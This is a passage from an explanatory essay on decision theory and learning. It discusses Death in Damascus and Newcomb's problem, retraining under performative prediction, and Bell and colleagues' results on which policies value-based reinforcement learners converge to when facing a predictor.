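Suppose the man could stop anywhere on the road. Let $\theta$ be his position, from 0 in Damascus to 1 in Aleppo. Death waits in Aleppo if $\theta$ is at least one half and in Damascus otherwise. The man's chance of dying falls linearly with his distance from Death, so it is $\theta$ when Death is in Aleppo and $1-\theta$ when Death is in Damascus. If the man stops at 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, he dies with probability 0.51 either way. Every fixed stopping place has a loss of 0.5 on the pooled data, so the gap between that and his actual loss is only 0.01.

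The road adds options, so Armendt's warning about changing the problem applies to it as well as to the coin. A coin could not replace the road, because the man would still always go to one end or the other.

Intermediate options are useful only if the loss is also convex. On the road, the loss is linear in the man's stopping place for each of Death's two possible locations. If Death could wait anywhere on the road and always chose the man's stopping place, the loss would peak where Death stood and fall away on both sides, so it would no longer be convex. Whatever mixture the man used, at least one of the two cities would be, on average, at least half the road away from him, so the gap would be at least $\tfrac12$. Farina and Perdomo's nonconvex counterexample has the same form but uses squared distance.

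### Many rounds and a single act

The school's loss grows with every round of a retraining cycle, because each round's group adds to it. Unless someone penalises hesitation, the man in Death in Damascus can change his mind repeatedly before morning without affecting his payoff, which depends only on the act he finally performs.

Averaging also works differently in the two cases. A no-regret algorithm produces a mixture of models that the school has deployed, and data on how each one did. The man's successive intentions produce no such data. Even if he has leaned towards each city half the time, he ends up in only one, and Death has predicted which one.

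However, the man knows more than a school does. He knows the payoffs and how accurate Death is, so he can calculate the tie at $p = 0.5$ without trying anything. A school doesn't know the distribution map and has to deploy forecasts to discover that there is a cutoff. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar distinction. They regard repeated optimisation as a description of the forecaster's internal reasoning when it already has a belief $f(p)$ about what each forecast would lead to, and as a description of training when only samples of outcomes are available. They see no strict divide between the two, because the same optimisation method could be used in either.

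### A learner that meets Death every day

Bell and colleagues study a case between these two, in which a learner repeatedly faces the same predictor without knowing how the predictor works. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's reward depends on the situation and its action. In their model, the Newcomblike decision process, rewards and later situations can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

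The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers let the car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which style it is using. Careful days might have far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front of them. Careful driving then makes journeys longer and loses some of its safety benefit. The experiment measured the effect of a careful action under a mixed policy, which differs from the effect of a careful policy.

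In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent's reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. Death picks his city by a separate random draw with the same probabilities as the agent's policy, so he responds to those probabilities rather than to the city the agent actually picks. An agent that always chooses the same city gets 0, while one that chooses each city with probability one half gets 5 on average, the best possible result. Bell and colleagues think this kind of predictor is realistic for software, which can act almost randomly even if others know its source code and therefore its probabilities.

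They point out that the problem would become an ordinary one if the predictor foresaw the act itself with a fixed accuracy. If Death were right 99% of the time, each city would give an average reward of 0.1. A learner would find the two equally good, as evidential decision theory does, and nothing would make it cycle. The school does cycle when students respond to the drawn forecast, because retraining uses data from the forecast the school deployed to score forecasts it did not deploy. The reinforcement learners that Bell and colleagues study record only the rewards of actions they have taken.

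### Why such learners settle only on ratifiable policies

These learners are "value-based". They keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In a problem with a single situation and no concern for later rewards, the learner updates the estimate for the action it took by

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q + \alpha_t\,r,$$

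where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate in round $t$.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps encountering. The theorem requires that the learner's value estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges, and that the learner eventually takes an action with the highest estimated value almost all the time.

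The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy settled while still using an action that was worse, given that policy, than some other action. With accurate estimates, the learner would eventually detect the difference and move to the better action, so the policy would not have settled. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if rewards change continuously with the policy, the learning rates are suitable and the learner keeps trying every action.

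In Newcomb's problem this leads the learner to the worse policy. In their version, taking only the opaque box pays 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case. If $x$ is the probability of taking only the opaque box, the policy earns $5 + 5x$ on average, which is highest at $x = 1$. But for any fixed $x$, taking both boxes pays more, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on that policy, which earns 5 instead of 10. Retraining likewise moved away from the optimal model of the biased coin.

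Without continued exploration, a weaker condition applies. The actions the policy still uses must be equally good, but actions it has abandoned may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including the policy of taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. A learner that stopped exploring early could therefore, by luck, stay with that policy, which is the better one.

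#### Continuity again

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's theorem, which also gives a stable model when the data change continuously with the model. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. For example, if Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, no policy is ratifiable, whether the agent picks one city or randomizes between them.

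They defend the assumption by considering how a predictor would find out the probabilities. Even with the agent's source code, calculating them exactly may be infeasible, but the predictor can run the code several times and count. Suppose Death runs it three times and goes to the city that comes up most often. He then goes to Aleppo with probability

$$r = q^3 + 3q^2(1-q),$$

which is 0.648 for $q = 0.6$ and exactly one half for $q = \tfrac12$. The fair coin is ratifiable again. With more runs the curve gets steeper around one half, but it has a jump only in the limit of infinitely many runs. The teachers whose cutoffs differed slightly gave the school a stable forecast in the same way.

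### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share of random trials, and this share shrinks over time. At any moment, it chooses either Aleppo or Damascus almost all the time. The only ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus gives each city probability one half, so an epsilon-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge to any policy.

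A softmax learner can do better because it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is its estimate of the action's value. The temperature $\tau$ falls towards zero during training, so nearly equal estimates can then produce any mixture. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3 and has an average reward of 6.67. The learner holds that mixture only if its estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus by about $0.69\,\tau$, a difference that shrinks as the temperature falls. In simulations with 20,000 or more runs for each cooling schedule, the learners reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

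Slow cooling does not always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action "Repellor Problem" in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often. Near that policy, an action's reward rises with its own probability, so any small imbalance makes the favoured action look better and the imbalance grows. They prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring, with the same learning rate for all actions, almost surely never converges to that policy. Retraining in the linear model with $b = 1.5$ also could not reach its stable model, because small deviations from it grew.

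#### How often each action occurs

A learner's policy might keep changing even as the share of rounds in which it takes each action converges. Bell and colleagues prove conditions that these long-run shares must satisfy in problems with a single situation, for learners that are nearly deterministic at every moment. An action's committed reward is the reward it yields when the policy always takes it.

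- All actions with a positive long-run share have the same committed reward.
- If more than one action has a positive share, then for each of them some other action pays at least as much while the policy is taking it. Otherwise the learner would never leave.
- If the learner keeps trying an action whose share falls to zero, that action must look poor in one of two ways. Either it pays no more than the common committed reward while the policy takes one of the lasting actions, or its own committed reward is lower. This assumes that the learner makes nearly all its trials of the action while its policy is close to one of the lasting actions.

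In the symmetric Death in Damascus, each city has a committed reward of 0 and gives a reward of 10 while the policy chooses the other city. The conditions rule out a learner that spends almost all its time in one city, so if the shares of time settle, both are positive. Even with an equal split, the learner's average reward approaches 0, because Death responds to each day's policy and that policy is almost certain to choose one particular city, whereas tossing a fair coin each day would average 5.

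In the asymmetric version, if the learner's shares of time in the two cities settle, it spends nearly all its time in Aleppo and gets about 5 a round, a quarter less than the mixture would yield. The two cities cannot both keep a positive share, because always going to Aleppo yields 5 and always staying in Damascus yields 0. The remaining city cannot be Damascus, because Aleppo would yield 10 while the learner was staying in Damascus and 5 if it moved for good. The learner's occasional trials of Damascus yield 10 and eventually make Damascus look better. It then switches, but Death follows, and a few rounds with no reward are enough to send it back to Aleppo.

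These theorems apply only if the shares settle, and Bell and colleagues suspect that sometimes they don't. Their suspected example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the learner, where the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept swinging between actions, and the swings lasted longer and longer. Bell and colleagues have not proved that this continues forever.

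### Judging whole policies

Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, and they still see value-based methods as the most realistic starting point. They also mention that a learner could instead estimate the expected reward of a whole policy rather than the value of each action. In principle, this learner could discover that a policy of taking only the opaque box earns 10, or that flipping a fair coin earns 5 against Death.

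*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. The paper implements an agent that considers a range of possible probability distributions and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across them is highest. This suits a learner that is uncertain whether any of its models of the predictor is right. The implementation covers problems with a single situation and finitely many outcomes, such as Newcomb's problem.

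For an institution that retrains, judging whole policies corresponds to searching for the optimal model instead of a stable one.
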